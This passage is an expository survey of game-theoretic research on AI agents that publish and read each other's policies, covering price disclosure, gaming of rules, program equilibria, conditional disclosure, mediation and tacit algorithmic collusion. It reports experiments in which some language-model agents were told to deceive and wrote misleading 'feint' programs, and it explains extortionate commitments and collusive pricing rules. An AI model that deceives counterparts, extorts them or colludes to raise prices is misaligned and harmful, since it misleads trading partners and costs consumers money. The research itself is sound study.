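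A buyer who tries to infer the seller's cost from its price can get it wrong by misjudging how much the seller thinks buyers value the product. A seller who thinks buyers value it at up to 120 would charge 80 when its cost is 40, but a buyer who assumed the seller's maximum was 100 would infer a cost of 60. Such errors help keep the seller's cost private, and publishing the formula prevents them. If the seller announces that its price is "50 plus half our cost", anyone can calculate the cost from any price it charges.

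Knowing the seller's cost helps a buyer get below 70 only after the seller's commitment expires. The buyer then knows that the seller would rather accept 45 than lose the sale. The seller's suppliers may use the information too, since learning that the seller makes 30 on each sale gives them a reason to ask for more.

A seller can make its cost harder to infer, with little loss of profit, by rounding its price. If it rounds its best price to the nearest 10, a price of 70 is consistent with any cost between 30 and 50. The rounded price is never more than 5 away from the best one, so average profit falls by at most 0.25.

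Canetti and colleagues describe a stronger defence that uses a trusted mediator. The seller tells the mediator the price, and the buyer states a value. The mediator reveals the price only if the value is at least as high, and otherwise says only that the price is higher. If the price is 70, a buyer who states a value of 60 learns only that it is above 60. This depends on the mediator keeping the price secret, as Goethe found, but cryptographic methods can remove the need for a mediator.

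### Changing to fit the rule

If the seller publishes that customers who leave and return a week later get a discount, people who would have paid the full price will do the same. In *The Algorithm Game*, Bambauer and Zarsky (2018) define gaming as a deliberate change in behaviour that alters an algorithm's estimate of some quality without altering the quality itself. A person who buys carrots without eating them and puts a fitness tracker on the dog is gaming a health score, but a person who starts to exercise isn't, because exercise improves their health.

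A customer could use four tactics against a pricing agent. Avoidance means keeping the agent from assessing them at all, for example by buying through a reseller. Altered conduct means changing what the agent observes, such as by pretending to lose interest. Altered input means giving the agent false information, such as claiming to be a student. Obfuscation means flooding the agent with misleading data, perhaps by using many accounts to request quotes the customer doesn't intend to accept.

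Bambauer and Zarsky leave aside rules that sort people by willingness to pay, because auctions and similar designs can get people to reveal it honestly. A seller that uses an incentive-compatible mechanism is therefore less vulnerable to gaming than one that guesses what each customer would pay from their behaviour.

*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models gaming as a game between a "jury" and a "contestant". The jury publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people. The contestant reads it and may then change their own features at a cost. The jury wants to accept the people who deserved it before they made any changes. The contestant gets 1 if accepted and −1 if rejected, so a contestant who would otherwise be rejected will change their features if doing so gets them accepted and costs less than 2.

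"Strategic Classification" gives the example of a school that notices that children from homes with many books do well. If it admits children on this basis, parents can fill an attic with books that nobody reads. Suppose the school wants children from homes that had at least 100 books to begin with, and parents will buy up to 40 more to get a place. If the published threshold is 100, families that started with 60 books can get in. If it is 140, only families that started with at least 100 get in, but those that started with 100 to 139 have to buy more books even though the school already wanted their children.

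Raising the threshold works because of the way costs behave in this example. Hardt and colleagues call a cost separable if the cost of changing from *x* to *y* has the form

max{0, *c*₂(*y*) − *c*₁(*x*)}

so that it depends on one number for where the person ends up and another for where they started. For such costs, they found a fast method for learning a rule that is close to the best possible. For costs in general, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, meaning that no known method can do it quickly in all large cases.

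The researchers tested their method on 7,076 posts from a Brazilian social network, half of them spam. Spammers lose business if they remove a link from a message, but they can change its length with almost no effort, so the method accounted for how hard each feature is to change. It outperformed a standard classifier even when the simulated spammers gamed it only a little and the assumptions about difficulty were partly wrong. The researchers chose those assumptions themselves, and no real spammers could respond to the method. Even so, a seller could apply the idea by basing a bulk discount on orders a customer has already paid for rather than on a promise to order more.

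### When disclosure does little harm

People often can't game a rule even when they know it. Cofone and Strandburg (2019), in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, identify several conditions that limit the harm. People may be unable to change a factor the rule uses, or the change may not be worth making. They may have to change many factors together. Some factors are so obviously relevant that people would have guessed them anyway. In other cases, the decision-maker should welcome the change because it makes the person more deserving or corrects a mistake in the rule.

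It isn't always clear whether changing behavior to suit a policy makes someone more deserving. Bambauer and Zarsky count it as gaming when people who hope to buy a home start using credit cards and paying them off to build a credit record. Cofone and Strandburg think that someone who pays debts on time to improve a credit score probably becomes a better borrower. The answer depends on whether the habit makes people reliable or is only a sign that they already are. A seller that offers a discount for fast payment avoids this question because it wants the fast payment itself.

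One compromise is to publish the factors without their weights, as Cofone and Strandburg note that banks and credit bureaus do. The seller could disclose that order size, payment speed and season affect its prices and that the customer's address does not. Customers could then object to a factor they thought unfair, but would find it harder to work out the cheapest way to earn a discount. They also couldn't predict their own price, so the disclosure would help them more in judging the seller than in planning a purchase.

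The weights may not stay secret for long. Hardt and colleagues point out that outsiders can often learn a rule from its decisions, and a buyer's agent could do this by requesting thousands of quotes. Secrecy can also favour the wrong people. Bambauer and Zarsky observe that drug-smuggling organisations know more than innocent travellers about where the police tend to stop cars. Similarly, a business that buys from the same seller every day would learn a hidden pricing rule long before an occasional customer. Publishing the rule would reduce that advantage.

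Cofone and Strandburg warn that organisations have reasons to exaggerate the danger of gaming. A rule that relies on poor evidence is easy to game, so the organisation can cite a real threat to justify hiding the rule, and so also avoid criticism of the evidence. Their example is a software company that screens job applicants by whether they subscribe to computer magazines. Applicants who know this can subscribe. If the company used grades from software engineering courses instead, it could publish the criterion and might get better-trained applicants.

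Hiding a rule can increase the number of mistakes the decision-maker makes. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (Shao, Xie and Yang, 2025) studies people who cannot see the current rule and instead respond to a weighted average of past ones, as university applicants might do with earlier admission cut-offs. In the usual model, people who see that they cannot meet the current rule leave their features unchanged, so the decision-maker observes their true features. People who are guessing may make changes that don't help them, and these changes make it harder for the decision-maker to learn to classify people correctly.

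In the worst case, hiding the rule multiplies the number of mistakes by a factor that depends on the setting. In one setting, the factor is 1/(1 − γ), where γ measures how much weight people still give to older rules, so it is about 10 when γ is 0.9. In another, it is the largest number of different starting profiles that people can make look the same. These are worst-case results for decision-makers who don't randomise, so they don't show that hiding a rule usually backfires.

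### Publishing the odds but not the draw

The economic argument for vagueness is strongest when someone has to do several things and the payer can reward only what it measures. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, trace the idea to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that candidates for the civil service would study the whole syllabus if they didn't know what the examiners would ask. They also cite an influential ranking of US law schools whose formula was public. Some schools cut their full-time student numbers to raise their median test scores, or created jobs for their own graduates to improve their employment figures.

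In one model, a worker divides effort between two tasks. The employer wants a balance, but only the worker knows which task is easier. If the employer publishes a simple rate of pay for each task, at least one type of worker will neglect a task, even if the employer offers a choice of pay schemes. In some cases, the employer does better by committing to choose at random between two schemes that each favour a different task, and keeping the result secret until the work is finished.

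Suppose a worker has ten hours and faces two equally likely pay schemes. One pays 10 an hour for the first task and 2 an hour for the second, and the other does the reverse. Ten hours on the first task would earn either 100 or 20, while five hours on each would earn 60 under both schemes. The average is 60 either way, so a worker who dislikes risk and finds the tasks about equally easy will divide the time. The employer can publish both schemes and their odds without losing this effect.

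This arrangement exposes the worker to risk, and the employer has to pay more to compensate. Ederer and colleagues prove that publishing a definite scheme is better if the employer already knows which task the worker prefers, if the worker is not cautious enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer gains too little from balanced effort across the tasks. Keeping the draw secret is better when the worker only slightly prefers one task to the other, when the worker strongly dislikes risk and the employer can measure performance accurately, or when errors in measuring the two tasks tend to go in the same direction.

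A company could use this method with suppliers who compete on both price and delivery time. It could publish two scoring rules and the odds of using each, then wait until the bids were in to reveal which one applied. The method would have little effect on a supplier's agent instructed to maximise average profit, because that agent would bid without regard to risk. The company's own agent would also have to choose between the rules at the stated odds, which a language model may not do reliably unless a separate program makes the random choice.

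## Agents that read each other's policies

If both deployers publish a response policy, each agent can read the other's before it acts, and its own policy can depend on what it finds there. In the earlier notation, the other side's policy π′ becomes a third input:

*a* = π(*s*, *h*, π′)

A seller could then publish a rule such as "we reveal our costs to any buyer whose policy promises to reveal how much they value the good". Game theorists have studied such rules mostly through the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players do better if both cooperate than if both refuse, but each does better by refusing, whatever the other does.

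### Cooperation between identical programs

The game theorist Caspar Oesterheld described a simple version of the game in an interview for *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026). Two strangers each choose between keeping $1 and giving the other $3, and each cares only about their own money. The first player's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Give | Keep |
|---|---|---|
| Give | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
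| Keep | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Keeping pays $1 more than giving, whatever the other player does. If they play once, each player keeps and ends up with $1, although each would have had $3 if both had given.

Tennenholtz (2004), in *Program Equilibrium*, let the players submit computer programs that can read each other. Suppose both submit a program that gives if the other program is identical to it and otherwise keeps. The programs match, so both players get $3. A player who submits anything else faces a program that keeps, and so gets at most $1. Neither player can gain by switching alone, and Tennenholtz calls such a pair a program equilibrium. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) finds the same program in earlier works by McAfee (1984), Howard (1988) and Rubinstein (1998).

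The program compares text rather than behaviour, so even a harmless rewrite can stop two programs from cooperating. One programmer might type an extra space, or write "if the programs differ, keep; otherwise give". The rewritten program would still give to a copy of itself, but it no longer matches the original, so both programs keep and each player gets $1. Two companies could agree on the exact text beforehand, but Oesterheld pointed out that they are unlikely to produce matching files if they write their policies separately and for complicated business.

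### Proof and simulation

One fix is to check what the other program will do, regardless of how its text is written. The program in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two such programs seem to be stuck, because the first must prove that the second will cooperate, which depends on whether the second can prove the same about the first, and so on.

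Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, ends the regress. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, state it as

□(□*P* → *P*) → □*P*

where □*P* means that *P* is provable. Let *P* be the statement that both programs cooperate. If *P* were provable, each program would find the proof and cooperate, which would make *P* true. This argument proves the statement "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true". By Löb's theorem, *P* itself is then provable, so both programs find a proof and cooperate.

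Real programs cannot search forever, so Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study a version that looks only for proofs up to a fixed length. Two copies still cooperate if the limit is high enough. Nobody can exploit such a program, because it cooperates only after proving that the other side will. However, no general method can prove what an arbitrary program will do, and an agent that runs on a large language model is a particularly hard case.

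The other repair is to run the opponent's program and copy its choice. If both programs do this, each simulates the other simulating it, endlessly. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved this by having the program cooperate unconditionally with a small probability ε and simulate otherwise. If ε is 5%, the chain of simulations stops after 20 programs on average. The last program cooperates and each earlier one copies that choice, so both players cooperate. An opponent that always keeps gets $4 in 5% of cases and $1 in the rest, an average of $1.15, so it would do better by cooperating, which gets it $3. Oesterheld compares the program to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that begins by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move.

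Simulation gets harder in larger groups. With three players, each program must simulate two others, so at an ε of 5% every simulation starts 1.9 new ones on average, and the total tends to grow. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025) designed programs that reach a much wider range of equilibria. They also proved that simulation cannot achieve everything that Tennenholtz's exact comparison can, unless the programs share a source of random numbers.

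### Language models as readers of code

*The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament for programs that could read each other's code, in which the top three ignored their opponents' code and played at random. Language models can now read some programs well enough to predict their behavior. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested models on 239 programs that people had written for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each program would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini predicted correctly for 88% of the programs after the researchers removed comments and descriptive class names, and for 84% after they replaced every name with a random string. Models made more mistakes on programs that use chance.

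The researchers then had agents based on Kimi K2, a Chinese model, write programs to play against each other. At each of ten stages, the agents read each other's previous programs and wrote new ones, which then played ten rounds. The games were the repeated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game, in which players move around a grid collecting coins. A player gains 1 point for taking a coin of their own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one.

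Some agents only had to maximise their score. Cooperative agents had to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, while deceptive agents could deceive wherever it helped. Another model, GPT-4o, classified the programs the agents wrote. Deceptive agents tried to exploit opponents most often, and only they made much use of feints, which are programs that seem designed mainly to mislead the opponent. They gained little from these tactics. Cooperative agents lost a moderate number of points to the other two kinds.

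Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which the more successful kinds of agent became more common. In the prisoner's dilemma, a population of cooperative agents and a population of deceptive ones were each stable. In the Coin Game, the agents that only maximised their score took over. The results come from one model and ten runs of each pairing, so they are weak evidence of how often deception would be advantageous elsewhere. The feints still matter to anyone who publishes a policy, because a program can run exactly as published and still be written to mislead its readers.

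### Strategies in plain language

Glass replaced code with strategies written as short English documents. In each round, one player, the "dictator", has 60 units and must either share them equally with the recipient or keep them all. The dictator's strategy may depend on the text of the recipient's strategy. Claude Opus 4.6, the adjudicator, received the rules and both documents, applied the dictator's strategy and returned a decision. Each of nine strategies played dictator to all nine, including a copy of itself, for a total of 81 decisions.

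Glass assumes that each extra unit is worth less than the one before, and values an amount *v* at ln(1 + *v*). Taking everything is then worth 4.11 to the dictator, while sharing is worth 3.43 to each player. Sharing lowers the dictator's value by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by about five times as much.

The table lists every decision. Each strategy shared with all those it did not take from.

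| Strategy | Rule | Took from | Shares received | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror | Share with those who would share with me | Selfish | 8 | 59.06 |
| Cooperation coalition | Share with cooperators, but not with those who are too generous | Chivalry, Anti-exploiter, Universalizability, Intelligence, Generous, Selfish | 7 | 59.01 |
| Chivalry | Treat others as they would treat someone who always shares | Cooperation coalition, Conditional cooperator, Intelligence, Selfish | 7 | 57.65 |
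| Conditional cooperator | Share with those who reciprocate | Generous, Selfish | 7 | 56.30 |
| Anti-exploiter | Share with those who seem cooperative or kind | Selfish | 7 | 55.62 |
| Universalizability | Share with those whose copies would share with each other | Selfish | 7 | 55.62 |
| Intelligence | Share with those whose decisions depend on the recipient in a complex way | Generous, Selfish | 6 | 52.86 |
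| Generous | Always share | Nobody | 5 | 48.08 |
| Selfish | Always take | Everyone, including its copy | 1 | 40.43 |

Conditional sharers did best because the dictators who read their documents shared with them. Selfish never gave anything up, but only Generous shared with it. Generous did badly because it shared with all nine strategies, including Selfish, while four of them took from it. Mirror shared with eight strategies and received a share from the same eight.

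Two well-meant strategies can end up taking from each other. Cooperation coalition takes from Generous because Generous rewards Selfish. Chivalry punishes any strategy that would take from Generous, so it takes from Cooperation coalition, which takes from Chivalry in return. Two companies whose policies both promise fair dealing could similarly come into conflict over how to treat a third company.

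The value of sharing depends on Glass's assumption about how much extra units are worth. A company that cares only about average profit values 60 at twice 30, so splitting the money creates no gain. In Glass's simulations, this case is the borderline between cooperative and selfish populations. The result therefore applies better to dealings in which cooperation creates new value, such as a sale in which the buyer values the good above its cost.

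Plain-language strategies can also be misread. For example, Intelligence's decisions depend on the recipient, but it is unclear whether that means it "reciprocates". When Glass had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 repeat the 81 decisions, they agreed with the original adjudicator on 79 and 78 respectively, and all the disagreements were over borderline cases like this one. A player who looks less cooperative than it is loses a share worth 3.43, so players benefit from writing policies that are hard to misread. Safety filters also blocked eight of Claude Fable 5's rounds because they misclassified the text of Chivalry as a cybersecurity risk.

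Some policy documents have more than one correct reading. When Mirror meets its own copy, both sharing and both taking are equally consistent with the policy. The adjudicator chose sharing on the grounds that this type of strategy is cooperative in spirit. An agent trained for profit might interpret the same sentence differently.

The tournament does not test whether an agent would keep to the strategy it published. The adjudicator had no stake in the result and applied each document on the player's behalf, so no player could publish Mirror and then take.

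### Revealing a secret if the other side does

A published policy can also set conditions for revealing private information. Di Giovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, give the example of two countries close to war over territory. The first doesn't know how strong the second's army is. The second could admit inspectors to prove its strength, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first could then attack. So the second keeps inspectors out, and if the first thinks the second is probably weak, they go to war whenever the second is actually strong. With a conditional commitment, the second country could agree to admit inspectors only if the first had committed to a settlement and to not attacking the weak point.

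Di Giovanni and Clifton prove that when players can make such commitments, some set of commitments makes an outcome an equilibrium if the players could reach it together and it gives each of them, given what they know, at least as much as they could expect if the others punished them. Each player reveals their information and plays their part only if the others have made matching commitments. The players withhold their information from anyone who deviates and punish them. The possible equilibria include outcomes in which no possible gain is wasted. Without conditional disclosure, an outcome would also have to leave nobody with a reason to lie about their information, which in bargaining often means losing some worthwhile deals.

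The seller whose good costs 40 could use this. Its policy could be to reveal the cost and sell at the midpoint between cost and value to any buyer who reveals that value on the same terms, and to charge everyone else 70. A buyer who values the good at 60 would then pay 50, whereas with the firm price there was no deal. A buyer who values it at 100 would still pay 70, and nobody would pay more than before. The seller's average gain would stay at 9, while the buyer's would double from 4.5 to 9.

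This works only if neither side can lie about the figures. Di Giovanni and Clifton assume that players can prove what they reveal, and they say current systems lack the abilities in their model. A seller might prove its cost with invoices, but a buyer has no document that shows what a good is worth to them. The method suits facts that leave records, such as stock levels or competing written offers.

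### Bad equilibria, extortion and races to commit

Programs that read each other can also sustain bad outcomes. Duclaux and colleagues note that two programs that always keep are still in equilibrium. Tennenholtz proved that program equilibria can produce any feasible payoffs that give each player at least what they could get if the others tried to minimize their payoff. That minimum is $1 in the game above, so the equilibria range from $3 each to $1 each, and many pay the players unequally.

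A player can use this range for extortion. Suppose the first player publishes a program that gives with 40% probability if the other program is certain to give, and always keeps if it isn't. A second player who complies gets $1.20 on average, while one who refuses gets $1. If the first program can't be changed, the second player's best choice is to comply, and the first player then gets $3.60 on average.

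The first player loses nothing by carrying out the threat in this example. Carrying out a threat would often hurt both sides, as when a buyer threatens to abandon a deal that both need. A binding policy makes even that kind of threat believable, just as it makes a promise to cooperate believable.

If both players publish the extortionate program, neither is certain to give, so both keep and get $1. Each player would therefore like to publish first and leave the other to adapt. This creates a commitment race, in which deployers hurry to bind their agents before thinking their policies through. A deployer could deter extortion by publishing a refusal to comply, but the refusal has to reach the other side before that side commits. A trading platform could remove the advantage of going first by collecting both policies and revealing them together. Players in Tennenholtz's model likewise submit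 their programs without having seen each other's. The platform would still need a way to keep the two sides from making incompatible demands.

### Agreements that make conflict cheaper

Oesterheld and Conitzer proposed such a method, called a safe Pareto improvement, in 2022. A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one party better off and nobody worse off. Often the parties can't tell whether a proposal is one, because they disagree about what would happen without it. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) gives the example of two people who can either play Chicken, the game in which each driver hopes that the other will swerve, or receive $5 each. Which option is better for them depends on how they would play. A safe Pareto improvement leaves both sides at least as well off however they would have played.

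In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) work through a version of Chicken in which the second player can also concede, which gives the first player 8 and the second 0. The second player always does better by swerving, so would never choose to concede. Before playing, the two agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on slips of paper and to let the slips determine what they do.

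| Slips (first player, second player) | Payoffs in the original game | What they agree to do | New payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dare, dare | −9, −9 | Choose at random between both daring and both swerving | −2, −2 |
| Dare, swerve | 5, 1 | Second concedes, first pays 3 | 5, 3 |
| Swerve, dare | 1, 5 | Second concedes, first pays 5 | 3, 5 |
| Swerve, swerve | 3, 3 | Second concedes, first pays 4 | 4, 4 |

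Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Because this formula applies to every payoff, a player who would have dared in the original game has the same reason to write "dare" on the slip. In every outcome, both players do at least as well as they would have in the original game, without having to agree on who would have swerved. A clash, for example, gives each of them −2 instead of −9.

Two deployers could write something similar into their agents' policies. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) describes "renegotiation" programs, which first work out what the two original policies would do. If the result is wasteful and both programs allow renegotiation, they replace it with a result that is better for both parties. For example, a buyer and seller might agree in advance that their agents will extend the old contract for a month if they would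 otherwise break off talks.

The method depends on the players treating the new game like the old one, which *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) states as a formal assumption. A language model might not do this. An agent told to be tough could dare more often after reading that it would lose only 2 in a clash, which would reduce the deployers' benefit. The method also doesn't correct an unfair balance of power. A player who would have bullied the other into swerving still gets 5, although the victim now gets 3 instead of 1.

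### Mediating the choice of agents

In their 2026 position paper *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, Madmon and Tennenholtz propose intervening earlier, when deployers choose their agents. They treat this choice as a game in itself, because an agent's performance depends on which agents the other deployers choose. A mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, could ban some choices, recommend others or offer payments.

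A mediator can influence which of several equilibria the deployers reach by promising a payment. In one example, two deployers choose between free conversation and a structured format for their agents' negotiations. If both choose conversation, the first gets 5 and the second gets 3. If both choose the structured format, the first gets 3 and the second gets 5. If they choose differently, each loses 2. The mediator promises 8 to any deployer who chooses conversation while the other chooses the structured format. Conversation is then the better choice for each deployer whatever the other does, so both choose it and the mediator never has to pay. This works only if the promise is public and believable, and it means the mediator in effect decides which deployer gets 5.

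Madmon and Tennenholtz also used existing data on bargaining between language models. Two deployers choose among 13 models, and the payoffs are averages over many bargaining situations. Without mediation, the only equilibrium has one side using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the other Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Limiting both to Google's Gemini models, excluding one older version, would raise their combined payoff by about 11%. If that older version stayed available, the deployers could end up in a worse equilibrium than the original. Recommending pairs of models and giving deployers vouchers if both follow the advice would raise the combined payoff by about 30%. The vouchers would cost about 10% of the original combined payoff. These figures are calculated for rational deployers, and no platform has tried the scheme on real ones.

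A mediator can apply such rules only if it knows which agents the deployers are using, so deployers would have to disclose at least that to the platform, though not to each other. Mediation can also leave someone worse off. In another of the examples, banning a market-price tool raises the combined payoff from 7.80 to 8.47 but lowers the payoff of the deployer who would have used the tool from 3.90 to 3.85. Madmon and Tennenholtz acknowledge the problem and suggest that, in some settings, a mediator should have to ensure that nobody loses.

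## Rivals that read a pricing rule

Competitors can also read a public pricing rule. If a seller publishes how it will respond to a price cut, competitors may decide not to cut their prices. Prices can then stay above the competitive level without any agreement between the sellers, which economists call tacit collusion. Customers would pay more because the rule was published, even if the deployer had been completely open with them.

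### Why a matching rule stops price cuts

Suppose two sellers offer the same product to 100 customers, and neither has any costs. Customers will pay up to 10 and buy from whichever seller is cheaper. Both sellers charge 10, so they share the customers equally and earn 500 each.

If one seller cuts its price to 9 and the other stays at 10, the first gets all 100 customers and earns 900. The other seller then has reason to cut to 8, and this competition can drive the price down towards zero. But if the other seller's agent instantly matches any lower price, the cut to 9 attracts no new customers, and the seller who made it earns 450 from its 50 customers. A seller who knows about the matching rule does better to stay at 10 and earn 500.

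An agent that responds slowly gives the seller who cuts some time to profit. If the delay lasts for a fraction *d* of the selling period, that seller earns

900*d* + 450(1 − *d*) = 450 + 450*d*

This is more than 500 when *d* is more than one ninth. In a 30-day period, the cut is unprofitable if the agent matches it within three days. A cut to 9.90 gives up less on each sale, so the agent would have to match it within about seven hours to make it unprofitable.

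The matching rule prevents price cuts only if the rival knows about it. Publishing the rule saves the rival the expense of discovering it by cutting its own price. The rival would charge customers less in the meantime, and might need several attempts to tell a matching rule from a coincidence.

The rival also has to believe that the rule will last. While the rival charges 10, the seller with the matching rule could cut to 9 and earn 900. *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (Brown and MacKay, 2019) points out a similar temptation in its model, where a promise to match makes the rival choose the collusive price, and the seller who made the promise then wants to undercut that price.

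A rule that matches a rival's price increases as well as its cuts can push prices up. If both sellers charge 5, each earns 250. If only one raises its price to 10, it loses all its customers, but if the other's agent immediately matches the increase, each earns 500.

### Rules that rivals can decode

Salcedo (2016), in *Pricing Algorithms and Tacit Collusion*, modelled firms that commit to a pricing algorithm for a while, can revise it later, and can discover their competitors' algorithms over time. Salcedo proved that, under certain conditions, this inevitably leads to collusion, with the firms' long-run joint profits close to a monopolist's in every equilibrium.

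An example from *Supplemental Appendix to Pricing with algorithms* (Lamba and Zhuk, 2026) helps explain why. Each cell gives the two sellers' profits per customer, starting with the seller who chooses the row.

| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| High price | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| Low price | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the sellers chose prices only once, both would choose the low price and earn 1 per customer. Suppose instead that one seller installs an algorithm that copies the other's last price, and can't replace it for a long time. Once the other seller works out what the algorithm does, it can expect to earn 2 per customer by keeping its price high, but only 1 by keeping it low.

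*AI, Algorithmic Pricing and Collusion*, a study of self-learning algorithms, calls the practical relevance of Salcedo's result controversial because it assumes each algorithm can "decode" the others from time to time while they stay unchanged. This assumption is much more realistic when a deployer publishes its pricing rule and promises to keep it.

Lamba and Zhuk have a different objection, which publication does not answer. Salcedo's result holds when sellers revise their algorithms so rarely that they hardly care what happens after the next revision. Lamba and Zhuk measure how much they care by

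β = μ/(μ + *r*)

where μ is the average number of revisions a year and *r* is the interest rate. At an interest rate of 5%, even a β of 0.5 means one revision every 20 years. Sellers who revise five times a year have a β of about 0.99, and at such values Salcedo's approach allows many outcomes besides monopoly.

*Pricing with algorithms* (2022) models sellers that use algorithms to set prices in response to a competitor's current price. The algorithms respond quickly, and each seller can occasionally replace its own. If only two prices are possible, an algorithm can always charge the high price, always charge the low one, copy the competitor or do the opposite. Suppose seller A always charges the low price. Seller B loses nothing by copying A, since B then charges the low price too. When A next revises its algorithm, it sees that B would copy a high price, so A also switches to copying and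 starts at the high price. Both then earn 2 per customer instead of 1.

If sellers can choose between only two prices, and demand meets standard assumptions, monopoly pricing is the only outcome in Lamba and Zhuk's model. With more prices, both sellers still earn more than they would under competition, and at least one eventually earns about as much as it would if both charged the monopoly price, or more. These results assume that a seller revising its algorithm considers only the competitor's current algorithm, not what either seller did before. Without that restriction, patient sellers can also end up competing, although Lamba and Zhuk consider the strategies this requires too complicated to be realistic.

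Keeping a pricing rule secret makes little difference in this model, because a seller can briefly try each possible price and watch how the competitor responds before choosing a new algorithm. With 20 possible prices, this takes at most 20 quick changes. Publication would reveal much more about a rule that also depends on stock, costs or a customer's history, because the seller can't vary those to see what happens.

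A competitor may also profit from noticing that a seller matches its prices. The US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon in 2023, alleging that the company used a secret algorithm to identify products whose prices rivals tended to match. The commission says Amazon raised those prices and kept the increases once competitors followed, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *Why AI Pricing Doesn't Always Drive Prices Higher*. Amazon rejects the allegations. If the rivals had published their matching rules, a seller could have identified those products without an algorithm.

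### When one seller is faster

Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for allergy drugs from five large online retailers in the United States between April 2018 and October 2019. Two retailers could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly. The daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one for the same products, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more. The fast retailers changed prices more often in the days after a slow one did, which suggests their software was responding to that change.

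Their model explains how a difference in speed can raise everyone's prices. Two sellers offer similar but not identical products at no cost, and each sells

*q* = 1 − own price + other's price

If the two sellers set prices at the same time, both charge 1. If one can respond to the other, its best response is halfway between 1 and the other's price. The slower seller knows the faster one will undercut any price above 1, so it gains less from a low price. If it raises its price, the faster seller partly follows. The table shows what happens as the response gets quicker and when both sellers commit to a particular rule.

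| Situation | Slower seller's price | Faster seller's price | Slower seller's profit | Faster seller's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal speed, no rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| One responds halfway through the period | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.21 |
| One responds at once | 1.50 | 1.25 | 1.13 | 1.56 |
| Both respond at once, charging 1 plus a third of the other's price | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |

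In the last row, each seller charges 1 plus a third of the other's price, and both end up at the price a cartel would set. Neither can earn more by changing its own rule, and neither threatens a price war. Each seller also responds less to the other's price than it would under ordinary competition, where it would charge 0.50 plus half of that price. A regulator who read the rule would need detailed knowledge of demand to see anything wrong with it.

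Brown and MacKay fitted a version of the model to the allergy-drug market. They estimated that differences in pricing speed raised average prices by about 5% and profits by about 10%, compared with a market where all five retailers set prices at the same time. These estimates rely on assumptions about demand and use Google searches as a proxy for market share.

*Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) adds a longer-lasting commitment. The fast seller chooses a target price for its rival and commits to undercutting any other price the rival charges. The rival does best to charge the target price, even though it cares only about its immediate profit. The outcome can be worse for consumers than a cartel. If the fast seller's algorithm instead matches the rival's price without delay, the cartel price is the only equilibrium.

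In the main version of this model, the rival knows the fast seller's rule. In another version, the rival doesn't look at the fast seller's price and gradually adjusts its own towards whatever brings in more profit. The fast seller can still push the rival's price above the competitive level by cutting its own price whenever the rival tries a lower one, so the rival concludes that price cuts don't attract many customers. The fast seller can therefore apply this pressure without publishing its rule, although publication makes it more direct.

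### People and language models choosing rules

Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues (2026), in *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes*, tested which pricing rules people choose. Participants used a dashboard like those sold to online retailers to set a starting price and how to respond when they were winning or losing the sale. Two participants' rules then competed for 50 periods, with prices from 2 to 10 and no costs. In each period, the seller with the lower price made the sale. The dashboard allowed 67,068 different rules, and every price from 2 to 10 could be an equilibrium.

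Average prices were highest when the dashboard offered a ready-made tit-for-tat rule. Advice from a language model did not raise them further. When language models chose the rules themselves, those that reason before answering often chose tit for tat and set much higher prices than people did. Models that don't reason first more often chose to undercut and ended up with low prices.

Participants committed to their rules before seeing their opponent's, so the experiment doesn't measure the effect of publication. But with so many possible equilibria, a seller has to guess what price its rival is aiming for, and a published rule would make that guess much easier.

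### High prices without reading anyone's rule

Dorner (2021) argued in *Algorithmic collusion* that economists and lawyers had underestimated how hard it is for algorithms to collude. An algorithm may model its rival poorly, partly because it has to account for the rival's model of it. Algorithms may also lack a way to communicate or to commit to cooperating, and they have no shared norms. Dorner thought it was probably too early to change antitrust law for self-learning algorithms, but thought new laws might already be justified where several firms use one central pricing algorithm.

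A binding published policy makes it much easier for rivals to understand an agent's strategy and for the agent to commit to it. Algorithms have also become better at reading strategies since Dorner wrote, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner showed in tests on program code.

Evidence on self-learning algorithms has also grown, but most still comes from simulated markets. *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (Werner, 2025) compared algorithms with people in the same markets. With two firms, prices stayed the same or rose as more firms used an algorithm. With three, algorithms weakened competition only if most firms used one and the human sellers were inexperienced.

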